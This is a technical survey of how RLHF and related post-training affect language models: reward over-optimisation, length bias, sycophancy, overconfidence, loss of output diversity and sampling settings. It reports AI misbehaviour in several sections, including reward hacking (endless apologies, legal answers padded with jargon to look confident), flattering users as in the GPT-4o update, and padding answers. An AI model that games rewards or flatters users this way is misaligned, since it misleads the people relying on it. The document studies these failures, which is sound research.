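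Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus would stop the reference model from distorting the raters' preferences, and at the right weight the target would reproduce the raters' odds exactly. When Xiao and colleagues tried this on OPT-1.3B, the model's text became nearly random. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable each token is, was over 2,300, against about 7 with the usual penalty. To keep the text readable, they had to restore the penalty for texts to which the reference model assigns low probability. With this change, the divergence between Llama-2-7B's preferences and those of its reward model was 1.57 nats, compared with 2.23 under standard RLHF. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) also reports that training with an entropy bonus alone was fragile across model sizes, while training with a KL penalty stayed stable.

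### Over-optimising the reward model

Even with unbiased raters, a reward model overrates some answers, and RL makes those answers more common. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly. Because training rewarded apologies, the language model kept apologising until the run collapsed. When further training raises the reward model's score but lowers the real quality of the answers, researchers call it reward over-optimisation.

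Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this carefully. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of the labels, and optimised language models against those reward models. They then plotted the true reward R against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting language model.

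They optimised in two ways. One was RL. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a program draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The true reward first rose and then fell in both cases, along these curves:

- RL: R = d (a − b ln d)
- Best-of-n: R = d (a − b d)

The coefficients a and b are positive and fitted to the data, with different values for each method and reward model. The first term represents the initial gain and the second the growing damage. Under the best-of-n formula, R peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Under the RL formula, R returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

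Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly learned anything. RL moved much further from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did for the same gain, so a distance that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. Adding a KL penalty didn't change the true reward at any given distance, so it had the same effect as stopping the run earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

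If the reward model's score equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with high scores partly selects for noise that happens to be positive. The true reward then grows more slowly than the score, but it still grows. The fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues observed must have another cause, such as answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

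Later experiments confirmed the rise and fall for methods without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Quality improved and then declined as the KL divergence grew. When the constraint was weak, many runs peaked after a quarter of the training data. Gao's formula for RL fitted these results, but a simple quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape is less certain than the rise and fall. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between the two answers. In Gao's experiments, however, a larger language model had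 over-optimised as much as a smaller one.

Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they argue, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

The idea is that each nat of divergence lets a model select more strictly among its possible answers, but stricter selection stops helping once it requires more information about those answers than the comparisons provide. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the raters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained up to 99 per cent of the variation in the best reward reached, though a plain logarithm of M, the number of comparisons, did almost as well in several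 settings. If the rule is right, 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by only about 40 per cent. The rule also implies that the useful KL divergence is at most about ln M, or 11 nats for the 64,000 comparisons in Kirk and colleagues' experiment. That figure may not carry over to RL, because Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n sampling and a direct reweighting of sampled answers, which need less divergence than RL for the same gain.

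Collecting new comparisons during training also helps. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work in which repeatedly retraining the reward model slowed over-optimisation, though each round brought a smaller improvement than the last.

All three sets of experiments used another model's judgments as the ground truth. Because no human rated the answers, the experiments cannot reveal a bias in human raters, though they can show that a language model exploits differences between the reward model and the judging model.

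### Longer answers

Raters often reward length. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, reports that users tend to prefer long answers to concise ones and that reward models learn this preference. Many evaluators now correct for length when they compare models. Some of the preference is surely reasonable, since a longer answer can contain more useful information, but it becomes a problem when a model adds words that contribute nothing except length.

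Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier work in which DPO kept lengthening answers throughout training, even after their quality stopped improving. In their own experiments, they tested how well length alone could predict which answers had gained probability. They fitted each answer's log-ratio ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], the quantity that DPO adjusts, as a linear function of the number of tokens. Length explained far more of the variation in this log-ratio for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones.

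Length also explained more when the model had stayed close to its reference model. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little capacity, or one kept close to its reference model, relies on the simplest feature that separates preferred answers from rejected ones. If so, raising β is a poor way to prevent padding, because length may be among the first things the model learns. They also tested a version of DPO that corrects for length, which did better in comparisons adjusted for length. But over-optimisation continued and may have got worse, so the models must have been exploiting other features as well.

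### Flattery

A model is sycophantic if it tends to endorse what a user believes even when the belief is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when RLHF makes this more common. For a prompt that expresses a false belief, let A(y) be 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. The target distribution then changes the probability of agreement by

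Cov(A(y), exp(r(y)/β)) / Z

where the covariance is taken over answers from the reference model and Z is the constant from the target formula. Agreement becomes more likely exactly when exp(r(y)/β) has a higher average among the agreeing answers than among the others.

This average can behave differently from the average reward. Suppose the reference model agrees with a user's mistake in 20 per cent of its answers and corrects it in the rest. Every correction scores 0.5. One in ten of the agreeing answers is particularly charming and scores 2, and the others score 0, so agreement has an average reward of only 0.2. At β = 2, the share of answers that agree falls slightly, to 19 per cent. At β = 0.5 it rises to 37 per cent, and at β = 0.1 the model agrees almost every time. The highest scores count for more as β falls, so training can increase flattery even when the reward model scores honest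 answers higher on average. Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect is small if the reference model almost never agrees with the false belief, though a large enough reward can overcome this.

In computational experiments, researchers found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that the model's behaviour shifted as a result in every configuration they tried. They trace this bias to the comparisons used to train the reward model: if raters prefer responses that agree with them, the reward model will score agreement highly. By contrast, if an automatic check rewards agreement with a mistake, somebody specified the check badly.

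The best-known case of flattery in a released product is the update to GPT-4o that OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025, when GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the model flattered them. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

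OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It also suspected that the model's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse in some cases.

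Before release, the update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a flattering model will do well in such a trial if people reward flattery.

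OpenAI's explanation fits the theory, but the company called it an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the new reward. Several changes that had each looked beneficial individually were released together, so the episode can't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

### Overconfidence

A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the answers it gives a 70 per cent probability are right. Pretraining encourages this, because a model predicts text best when its probabilities match actual frequencies. Reward maximisation does not encourage it, even when the reward is perfectly accurate.

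Rewarding correct answers can make a model overconfident. Suppose a reference model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 on each of a set of two-answer questions. That answer is correct 70 per cent of the time, and the model cannot distinguish the cases where it is wrong. If a correct answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, sampling from the model's probabilities gives an average reward of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Always choosing the likelier answer gives 0.7, so training pushes the probability of that answer towards 1. At β = 0.1 the target distribution gives it over 99 per cent, though it is still correct only 70 per cent of the time. Typicality bias can increase the overconfidence by raising the probability of whichever answer sounds more familiar.

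In OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), the average gap between the model's probabilities and its accuracy rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, and the result may not apply to later models.

Users rarely see these probabilities. They judge a model's confidence by its wording, which can change independently of them. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained with RL on a proxy reward and tested on 320 new examples. Its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 examples wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. A "Confidence Theater Score",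 which measures how lawyerly an answer looks, rose from 0.84 to 0.98. This score doesn't measure calibration, and the reward did not come from human raters. Still, a reader without legal training would have had more reason to trust the answers after training, even though they were less reliable.

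## How much output diversity is lost, and at which stage of training

The training objective, raters' preference for typical wording and the way RL training proceeds are all reasons to expect less varied answers after post-training. How much variety is lost depends on what counts as a different answer. Researchers usually sample several answers to one prompt and compare them, and common measures can give conflicting results for the same set.

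### Measures of diversity

Suppose a user asks whether to get a cat, and a model answers twice. The table compares three possible pairs of answers. The last two columns give expected results, not computed scores.

| First answer | Second answer | Distinct words | Embedding distance | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, get a cat. | Sure, adopt one. | 7 of 7 | small | low |
| Yes, get a cat. | No, don't get a cat. | 6 of 9 | small | high |
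| Yes, get a cat. | Seven violins melt upward. | 8 of 8 | large | neutral |

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. The simplest lexical measure divides the number of different n-grams in a set of answers by the total number. The first pair, which gives the same advice twice, scores higher on this measure than the second pair, which gives opposite advice. Longer texts also score lower because they repeat more words, so Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, instead divide the number of different n-grams by the number expected from random draws in a text of the same length.

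An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The embedding distance between two answers is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 0 when the vectors point the same way and close to 1 when the answers are unrelated. Wording has little effect on this distance, but it can also be small between a "yes" and a "no" to the same question, because both answers are about the same thing.

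To detect contradictions, researchers use a classifier that estimates how likely one answer is to imply another and how likely it is to contradict it. The diversity score is

1 − average of [P(implies) − P(contradicts)]

A score of 0 means the answers imply one another, 1 means they are logically unrelated, and anything above 1 means they contradict one another on balance. The score separates the two cat answers, but it can't show whether contradictory answers reflect a range of views or confusion. The classifier was also trained on single sentences. On longer texts, it compares the first sentence of one answer with the first sentence of the other, the second with the second, and so on, so two answers that make the same points in a different order may be scored as different.

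The Vendi score converts similarities into an effective number of different answers. For K answers, a program puts the cosine of every pair into a K × K table, divides the table by K and finds its eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1. The score is

exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

which is the exponential of an entropy. If three of four answers are identical and the fourth is unrelated to them, the eigenvalues are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, and the score is 1.75. Four identical answers score 1 and four unrelated ones score 4. The Vendi score inherits the weaknesses of the embeddings, and it can't exceed the number of samples, so it reveals little about rare answers.

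Collision probability is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If a model gives one answer 75 per cent of the time and another 25 per cent, the collision probability is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. The inverse, 1.6, is again an effective number of answers. Since two long texts almost never match exactly, researchers either apply this measure to short answers or measure how similar the texts are instead of counting exact matches.

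None of these measures accounts for quality. The sentence about violins scores the same as the sensible paraphrase on distinct words and higher on embedding distance and contradiction, so a model that fails in many ways can appear more diverse than one that answers well.

### The early dispute over mode collapse

In 2022, a post on an AI safety forum popularised the term "mode collapse" for language models. Its author compared davinci, a base model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When the prompt asked for a random number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. When asked repeatedly whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same paragraph each time, saying that there is no single answer. The author attributed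 this lack of variety to RLHF.

But OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model, text-davinci-002. According to documentation it released in late November 2022, the company had fine-tuned the model on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had given the top mark. The author published a correction and admitted treating the assumption as fact for months. The example about bugs was also weaker than it had looked. When a commenter repeated the test, the model began its evasive answer about 36 per cent of the time and said that bugs are real in about half of its answers.

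A reply in 2023 tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The preference for 97 was gone, and on one prompt the base model had the lowest entropy of the three models compared. But the reply used only a handful of prompts, and its main measure was the entropy of a single token, the number. One critic objected that token-level entropy can miss the sameness that readers notice. An earlier OpenAI model, over-optimised for positive sentiment, had steered every story towards a wedding party. Such a model may have high entropy at each token and still end every story the same way.

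The dispute showed that a model can become strikingly repetitive without any RL. It left open which stage of training reduces diversity most, because OpenAI did not publish copies of the same model from before and after each stage.

### The Olmo 3 checkpoints

Later studies compared stages but reached different conclusions. As Karouzos and colleagues recount, one group found that diversity in storytelling fell most at DPO, another attributed the loss in creative tasks to the reward step, and a third found that SFT reduced variety in reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues suspected that the training data mattered as well as the method. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data and a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, after each stage.

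They tested 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each. One was the base model, and the other 12 came from three lines of post-training:

- Think writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT data were about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and RLVR followed.
- Instruct answers directly. Its SFT began from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model, and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without the reasoning. DPO and RLVR followed here too.
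- RL-Zero consists of six models to which the developers applied RL directly, with no SFT or DPO. Different variants received rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions, or a general mixture.

The 15 tasks included summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions on contested topics, and most tasks had 500 prompts. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and removed the reasoning before comparing the answers. The table gives the change in average embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

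| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think model lost most of its diversity at SFT, while the Instruct model lost a large part at DPO. The average Vendi score across the tasks fell from the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct answers out of 16 in the base model to about 1.8 in both finished models.

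The 38-point loss for Instruct is the net result of a fall and a partial recovery. Instruct began from the Think model after SFT, when diversity had already fallen to 38 per cent of the base level, and further SFT on broader data raised it to 62 per cent. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the opposite effects of the two SFT stages to their data. The first stage used examples from just two teachers, which they say cover a narrow range of answers that the model learns to reproduce. This is plausible, but the two stages also differed in starting point and format, and nobody trained a version in which only the number of teachers changed.

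The data may also explain why DPO reduced Instruct's diversity more. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that when a model's answers are already alike, the preferred and rejected answers both resemble its typical output, which gives DPO little difference to learn from. Instruct's answers still had some variety, which DPO could reduce. The researchers did not test this explanation, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO increased Instruct's diversity.

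RL had a small effect on average, even without a KL penalty, but the effect varied widely between tasks. On GSM8K, Instruct lost another 37 per cent of the base model's diversity in the RL stage.

The RL-Zero models kept 93 per cent of the base model's diversity, but this is weak evidence that RL is harmless to it. These models had improved very little, and a model that training has barely changed will keep most of its variety. They solved between 50 and 61 per cent of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model, 80 for Instruct and 93 for Think. Their stories beat the base model's only about half the time. The losses also depended on the reward. The variants trained on code kept less diversity than those trained to follow instructions, and the general variant kept only about half of the base model's diversity on open-ended everyday requests.

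The Olmo experiment does not test RLHF, because its RL stage used verifiable rewards instead of a reward model and had no KL penalty (β = 0). The DPO stage is closer to RLHF because both have the same target distribution, but some of its preference labels came from a GPT model instead of people. The best-known controlled test of RLHF is still Kirk and colleagues' summarisation experiment, in which RLHF made summaries less varied than SFT did.

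### Varied words, similar content

Olmo's answers became more similar in content but not in wording. On story prompts, the embedding distance between Think's answers fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while the lexical diversity score rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that post-trained models express the same content in varied language. Part of the lexical gain may reflect a low starting score, since base models tend to repeat their own phrases at low temperatures.

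The base model's stories were its most varied output, and their Vendi score fell from 6.9 effective answers to about 2.6 in the finished models. A language model acting as judge still preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time, so readers may well get better but more familiar stories.

On PRISM, a collection of prompts about values and controversial subjects, the embedding distance between Think's answers fell by 78 per cent. Its answers still contradicted one another on balance, whereas Instruct's no longer did. Think may have preserved a range of opinions, or it may have been inconsistent. None of the measures shows which opinions disappeared.

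Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering made the outputs similar. They inserted an empty reasoning block, which made the Think models answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 18 per cent on GSM8K and 32 per cent on geometry, but diversity hardly changed on most tasks. They conclude that the narrowing is in the weights.

The paper's figures for summaries do not fit that conclusion. Turning off reasoning raised the finished Think model's embedding distance from 0.16 to 0.32 on Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.35, and from 0.09 to 0.22 on CNN and Daily Mail articles. The summaries of those articles also became much worse, so the extra variety may consist largely of bad summaries. The conclusion holds up better for mathematics and contested topics.

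### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

A base model that gets half of its problems wrong will produce a range of wrong answers, and removing them lowers its diversity without any loss to the user. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from real narrowing by measuring embedding distance on six automatically checked tasks, first among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones. For example, if the distance falls by 0.10 among all answers and by 0.06 among correct ones, then 60 per cent of the loss is narrowing among correct answers.

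| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tasks) | 57–64% |
| Short Python problems (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

Most of the diversity lost on HumanEval was faulty code, while most of the diversity lost on IFEval was variety among answers that did what the user had asked. But the result for code depends on how diversity is measured. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct programs instead of their general-purpose text embeddings, the Think model's solutions were noticeably uniform.

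On GSM8K, the base model got about 8.5 of its 16 answers right, and these amounted to 1.7 effective answers. Think and Instruct ended with 1.3 to 1.6 effective correct answers on most of the tasks with automatic checks. This small difference probably understates the loss of diversity, because the finished models had more correct answers to compare (about 15 of 16 for Think on GSM8K), and a larger sample usually contains more distinct answers.

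This narrowing affects majority voting, which samples several answers to a problem and takes the most common one. On algebra problems, Think without reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics both solved about 49 per cent on the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points, against 7 for Think. The gap was larger on GSM8K, where voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4, but this was mostly because Think started at 93 per cent and had little room to improve.

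Voting, which reduces a model's outputs to the most common answer, can also lower accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the majority answer was less accurate than a single answer for every model, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

### Random choices, character names and other companies' models

Lost variety is easiest to see in tasks with no best answer. Peter West and Christopher Potts found that base models produce more diverse outputs than post-trained models (*Base models beat aligned models at randomness and creativity*, 2025, cited by Karouzos and colleagues).

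*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) counts the character names in 44,782 stories generated by 20 language models in four languages. Without any countermeasure, two randomly chosen characters shared a first name 7.3 per cent of the time on average, about the rate expected if names were drawn at random from just 14 equally common ones. The recurring names include Elara and Elias. When the prompt banned the usual names, the stories concentrated on other names, many of them invented, which suggests that the problem is not limited to a few overused words. Turning on a model's reasoning mode did not change its pattern of names, which agrees with the Olmo results on most tasks.

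Mozo Quesada and colleagues also cite two studies that bear on the cause. Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring story about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data, which is direct evidence that narrow examples can lead to narrow output. Liu found that SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After DPO, the answers to 40 to 79 per cent of TruthfulQA questions all had the same meaning. Liu's result matches Olmo's Instruct line, which on TruthfulQA still had 93 per cent of the base model's diversity after SFT and 45 per cent after DPO, but it appears to contradict the Think line, which lost diversity at SFT.

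A user who finds one model repetitive could switch to another company's model, but this helps only if the two models differ. Diversity within a model is separate from diversity between models. If ten models each kept repeating a different joke, a user could still get a new joke by switching. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) found strong similarity across a wide range of model families and sizes, according to Karouzos and colleagues. Some character names recur in models from several companies, but each model also has its own names that it uses especially often, such as Elara in Google's Gemma models.

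Shared answers matter more when many people rely on a few models. Each writer who accepts a suggested name gets a good one, and only someone who reads many of the stories will notice the repetition.

### Evidence against a universal collapse

Post-training can increase diversity when diversity is measured by the variety of usable answers. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with 108 programming prompts that described a function's inputs but left its purpose open. They sampled 32 programs per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models at different stages of post-training. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input, and two valid programs as different if their outputs differed for at least one input.

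By this standard, the post-trained models produced more diverse usable programs than the base models did. RL models also clearly beat SFT models, while DPO models showed no reliable advantage over SFT. The gains came from a larger share of working programs. When Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, those from RL and DPO models were more repetitive than those from SFT models.

Suppose an SFT model writes 32 programs, and the 12 that run do 10 different things. After RL, 28 run, and they do 18 different things. The user gains 8 usable ideas, but the number of repeats among working programs rises from 2 to 10. Larger sets contain more repeats by chance, so Shypula and colleagues compared pairs of programs in this part of their analysis and found that the preference-tuned models still repeated themselves more.

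Which result matters depends on how easily a user can discard failures. The post-trained model is the better source of ideas for someone who will read only 32 outputs. A researcher who can generate as many outputs as needed and check them automatically may prefer the model whose valid outputs differ most from one another. The experiment's standard of validity was also low, since a program could pass without doing anything useful.

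Shypula and colleagues found a similar pattern in stories written from 100 prompts. After post-training, the models' stories were more alike in theme, but their quality improved so much that a combined measure of quality and diversity rose. GPT-4.1 mini rated both quality and diversity, so the result depends on how reliable its ratings are. If they favour the polished style that post-training produces, the measured gain will be exaggerated.

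Another objection is that nearly all the figures above compare a model with its own earlier version, which may have been more varied than anyone would want. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, instead divided a model's collision probability by that of human answers to the same prompt. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers repeat more often than people's, and a ratio below 1 means they are more varied.

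One study tested four small post-trained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. It compared the models' outputs with people's, using a ratio that is above 1 when the model's outputs are more uniform. In one experiment, the models answered questions from three large opinion surveys while playing a person of a given age, sex, region and so on. Three of the four gave answers that were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the smaller Qwen model came close to the human level. On programming problems, the median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models wrote programs that were more alike than people's, and both Qwen models wrote programs that were less alike.

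The programming comparison is uneven because the human programs had all passed a programming site's tests, while the models' programs only had to parse as Python. Faulty programs may account for some of the Qwen models' extra variety, just as wrong answers inflated the Olmo base model's diversity. The survey result doesn't have this problem, because every answer was one of the listed options.

Skobelev and colleagues also explain mathematically why SFT has no fixed direction. Let p be the list of probabilities in the population that supplies the training examples, and q the list that a model ends up with. If one repeats the training many times on fresh samples, the average collision probability is

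E[C(q)] = C(p) + V + ‖b‖² + 2 p·b

V is the variance of the model's probabilities between runs, and b is their average error. V and ‖b‖² cannot be negative, so they can only increase repetition. The last term can be positive or negative.

Suppose people split evenly between two answers, so their collision probability C(p) is 0.5. If half of the training runs produce a model that gives the first answer 70 per cent of the time, and the other half produce one that gives it 30 per cent of the time, the errors average to zero. Yet each model has a collision probability of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so it is more repetitive than the population. Random error from limited data is enough to cause this. Now suppose 90 per cent of people choose the first answer and every run produces a model that chooses it 60 per cent of the time. The population's collision probability is 0.82 and the model's is 0.52, so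 the model is more varied than the population.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the two collision probabilities can differ by at most the square root of KL(p ‖ q). At a divergence of 0.01 nats, the gap is therefore no more than 0.1. A model that learns its examples well must end up about as varied as they are, whether they come from thousands of survey respondents or from two teacher models. But it can become less varied before it has learned them well. The smaller Qwen model started near the human level of repetition, became more than twice as repetitive as people when trained on a little survey data, and recovered with more examples.

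## Temperature and other sampling settings

Karouzos and colleagues sampled all their Olmo answers at a temperature of 0.6. A user who finds a model's answers too similar can raise the temperature without retraining the model, but this also makes nonsense more likely.

### What temperature does to probabilities

If a model gives token x the probability P(x), sampling at temperature T uses

P_T(x) = P(x)^(1/T) / Σ P(x′)^(1/T)

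where the sum runs over the vocabulary. At T = 1 nothing changes. As T approaches 0, the likeliest token takes all the probability, and always picking that token is known as greedy decoding. As T grows, all tokens approach the same probability. For any two tokens a and b,

ln [P_T(a) / P_T(b)] = (1/T) ln [P(a) / P(b)]

so temperature divides every gap in log-probability by T. These gaps are the same as the gaps between logits, the raw scores that the network computes before it converts them into probabilities.

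The table applies the formula to the four-joke example, as if each joke were a single token.

| | Joke 1 | Joke 2 | Joke 3 | Joke 4 (offensive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, T = 1 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Reference model, T = 0.5 | 0.533 | 0.300 | 0.133 | 0.033 |
| Target for β = 1, T = 2 | 0.394 | 0.309 | 0.252 | 0.044 |
| Target for β = 0.1, T = 2 | 0.633 | 0.202 | 0.165 | 0.000 |
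| Target for β = 0.02, T = 2 | 0.990 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

At T = 0.5, the reference model produces the offensive joke once in 30 answers instead of once in 10. The joke became rarer because it was already unlikely, not because it was offensive. If it had been the most likely of the four, with a probability of 0.40, the same setting would have raised its probability to 0.53.

Raising the temperature can partly undo the effect of training, depending on β. With β = 1, training had cut the offensive joke to about one answer in 160, and a temperature of 2 raises it to one in 23. With β = 0.1, the same temperature restores considerable variety, but the offensive joke remains very rare because more than 30 nats separate it from the first joke. With β = 0.02, the model still tells the first joke 99 per cent of the time at a temperature of 2.

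For whole answers, raising the target distribution to the power 1/T gives

π*(y)^(1/T) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1/T) exp( r(y) / (βT) )

A temperature of T therefore multiplies β by T, which weakens the reward's effect, but it also flattens the reference model's distribution. Making a β of 0.02 act like a β of 1 takes a temperature of 50. This would do little harm if the only possible outputs were four jokes, but a real reference model at T = 50 would produce almost random tokens, because the flattening would erase nearly all of what it had learned about grammar.

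In practice, programs apply temperature to one token at a time, so small risks add up over an answer. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of derailing the text, a 300-token answer stays on track 74 per cent of the time. If a higher temperature raises that chance to 1 in 100, the answer stays on track only 5 per cent of the time.

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) shows how fast the risk can grow as temperature rises. The prompt describes a rainbow as the result of the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something, but stops before naming it. At T = 1, the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3 per cent, and all tokens outside the six listed in the paper share 0.1 per cent. At T = 3, "light" falls to 34.4 per cent and the share of those unlisted tokens rises to about 46 per cent.

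### Top-p and min-p

Programs can exclude unlikely tokens by truncating the distribution before sampling. In top-p sampling, the program ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their total probability reaches a chosen p, such as 0.9. It discards the rest, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and draws a token. With p = 0.9, the reference model's first three jokes have a total probability of exactly 0.9, so the offensive joke can't appear.

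Min-p sampling, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced, discards every token whose probability is below a cut-off and rescales the rest. The cut-off is the most likely token's probability multiplied by a base threshold, usually between 0.05 and 0.1. In the rainbow example at T = 3, a base threshold of 0.1 gives a cut-off of 3.44 per cent, which leaves only "light" and "sunlight", at 80.9 and 19.1 per cent after rescaling. Top-p with p = 0.9 removes only the last tenth of the probability, so "light" rises to just 38.2 per cent and about 40 per cent still goes to tokens outside the listed six.

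These figures assume that the program applies the temperature before truncating. If it truncated first, both methods would keep only "light". Neither method can remove the most likely token, so when a harmful answer is the most likely one, truncation makes it more frequent.

*Min-k Sampling* (2026) proposes a cut-off that does not depend on temperature. Creative writing sampled with this cut-off at T = 10 still won 52.8 per cent of comparisons with greedy decoding. This suggests that the text stayed readable, but it is little evidence of variety, since even an extreme temperature has little effect when the cut-off leaves only a few tokens to sample from.

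Researchers disagree about how much min-p improves on older methods. Nguyen and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, on GSM8K. At T = 1.5, its accuracy was zero with temperature alone, 0.7 per cent with top-p and 18.4 per cent with min-p. At T = 0.7, top-p reached 36.1 per cent and min-p 35.2, so the model lost about half its accuracy at the higher temperature even with min-p. They also used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, on which random guessing would score about 25 per cent. At T = 3, min-p scored 24.6 per cent and every other method tested at that temperature scored below 6.

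Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-analysed the human ratings in the min-p paper. They found that the paper had left out a third of the scores, all for sampling with temperature alone. After they corrected for multiple testing, min-p was significantly better in only one of 12 comparisons. They also ran GSM8K at 31 temperatures between 0 and 3. When the methods were tuned equally, the best score with min-p was no higher than the best score with another method for most models.

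The GSM8K comparison measures peak accuracy, not variety, so it doesn't refute the claim that min-p limits the damage at high temperatures. But it suggests that a user who only wants correct answers can choose a lower temperature instead.

### Why more randomness may not mean more good answers

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, distinguish precision, the share of a model's outputs that are acceptable, from recall, the share of acceptable text that the model covers. Gibberish raises a model's entropy but not its recall. Since temperature never reduces a probability to exactly zero, they need a graded definition of coverage:

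recall at level c = Σ min( P(x), Q(x)/c )

Here P is the distribution of acceptable text and Q is the model's distribution. With c = 0.1, a text counts in full if the model gives it at least a tenth of its probability under P.

Proven upper bounds on precision and recall shrink as the temperature rises, towards a level that depends on the tiny share of all possible texts that is acceptable. For programming problems, an estimated 0.03 per cent of the vocabulary holds 90 per cent of the probability at a typical position.

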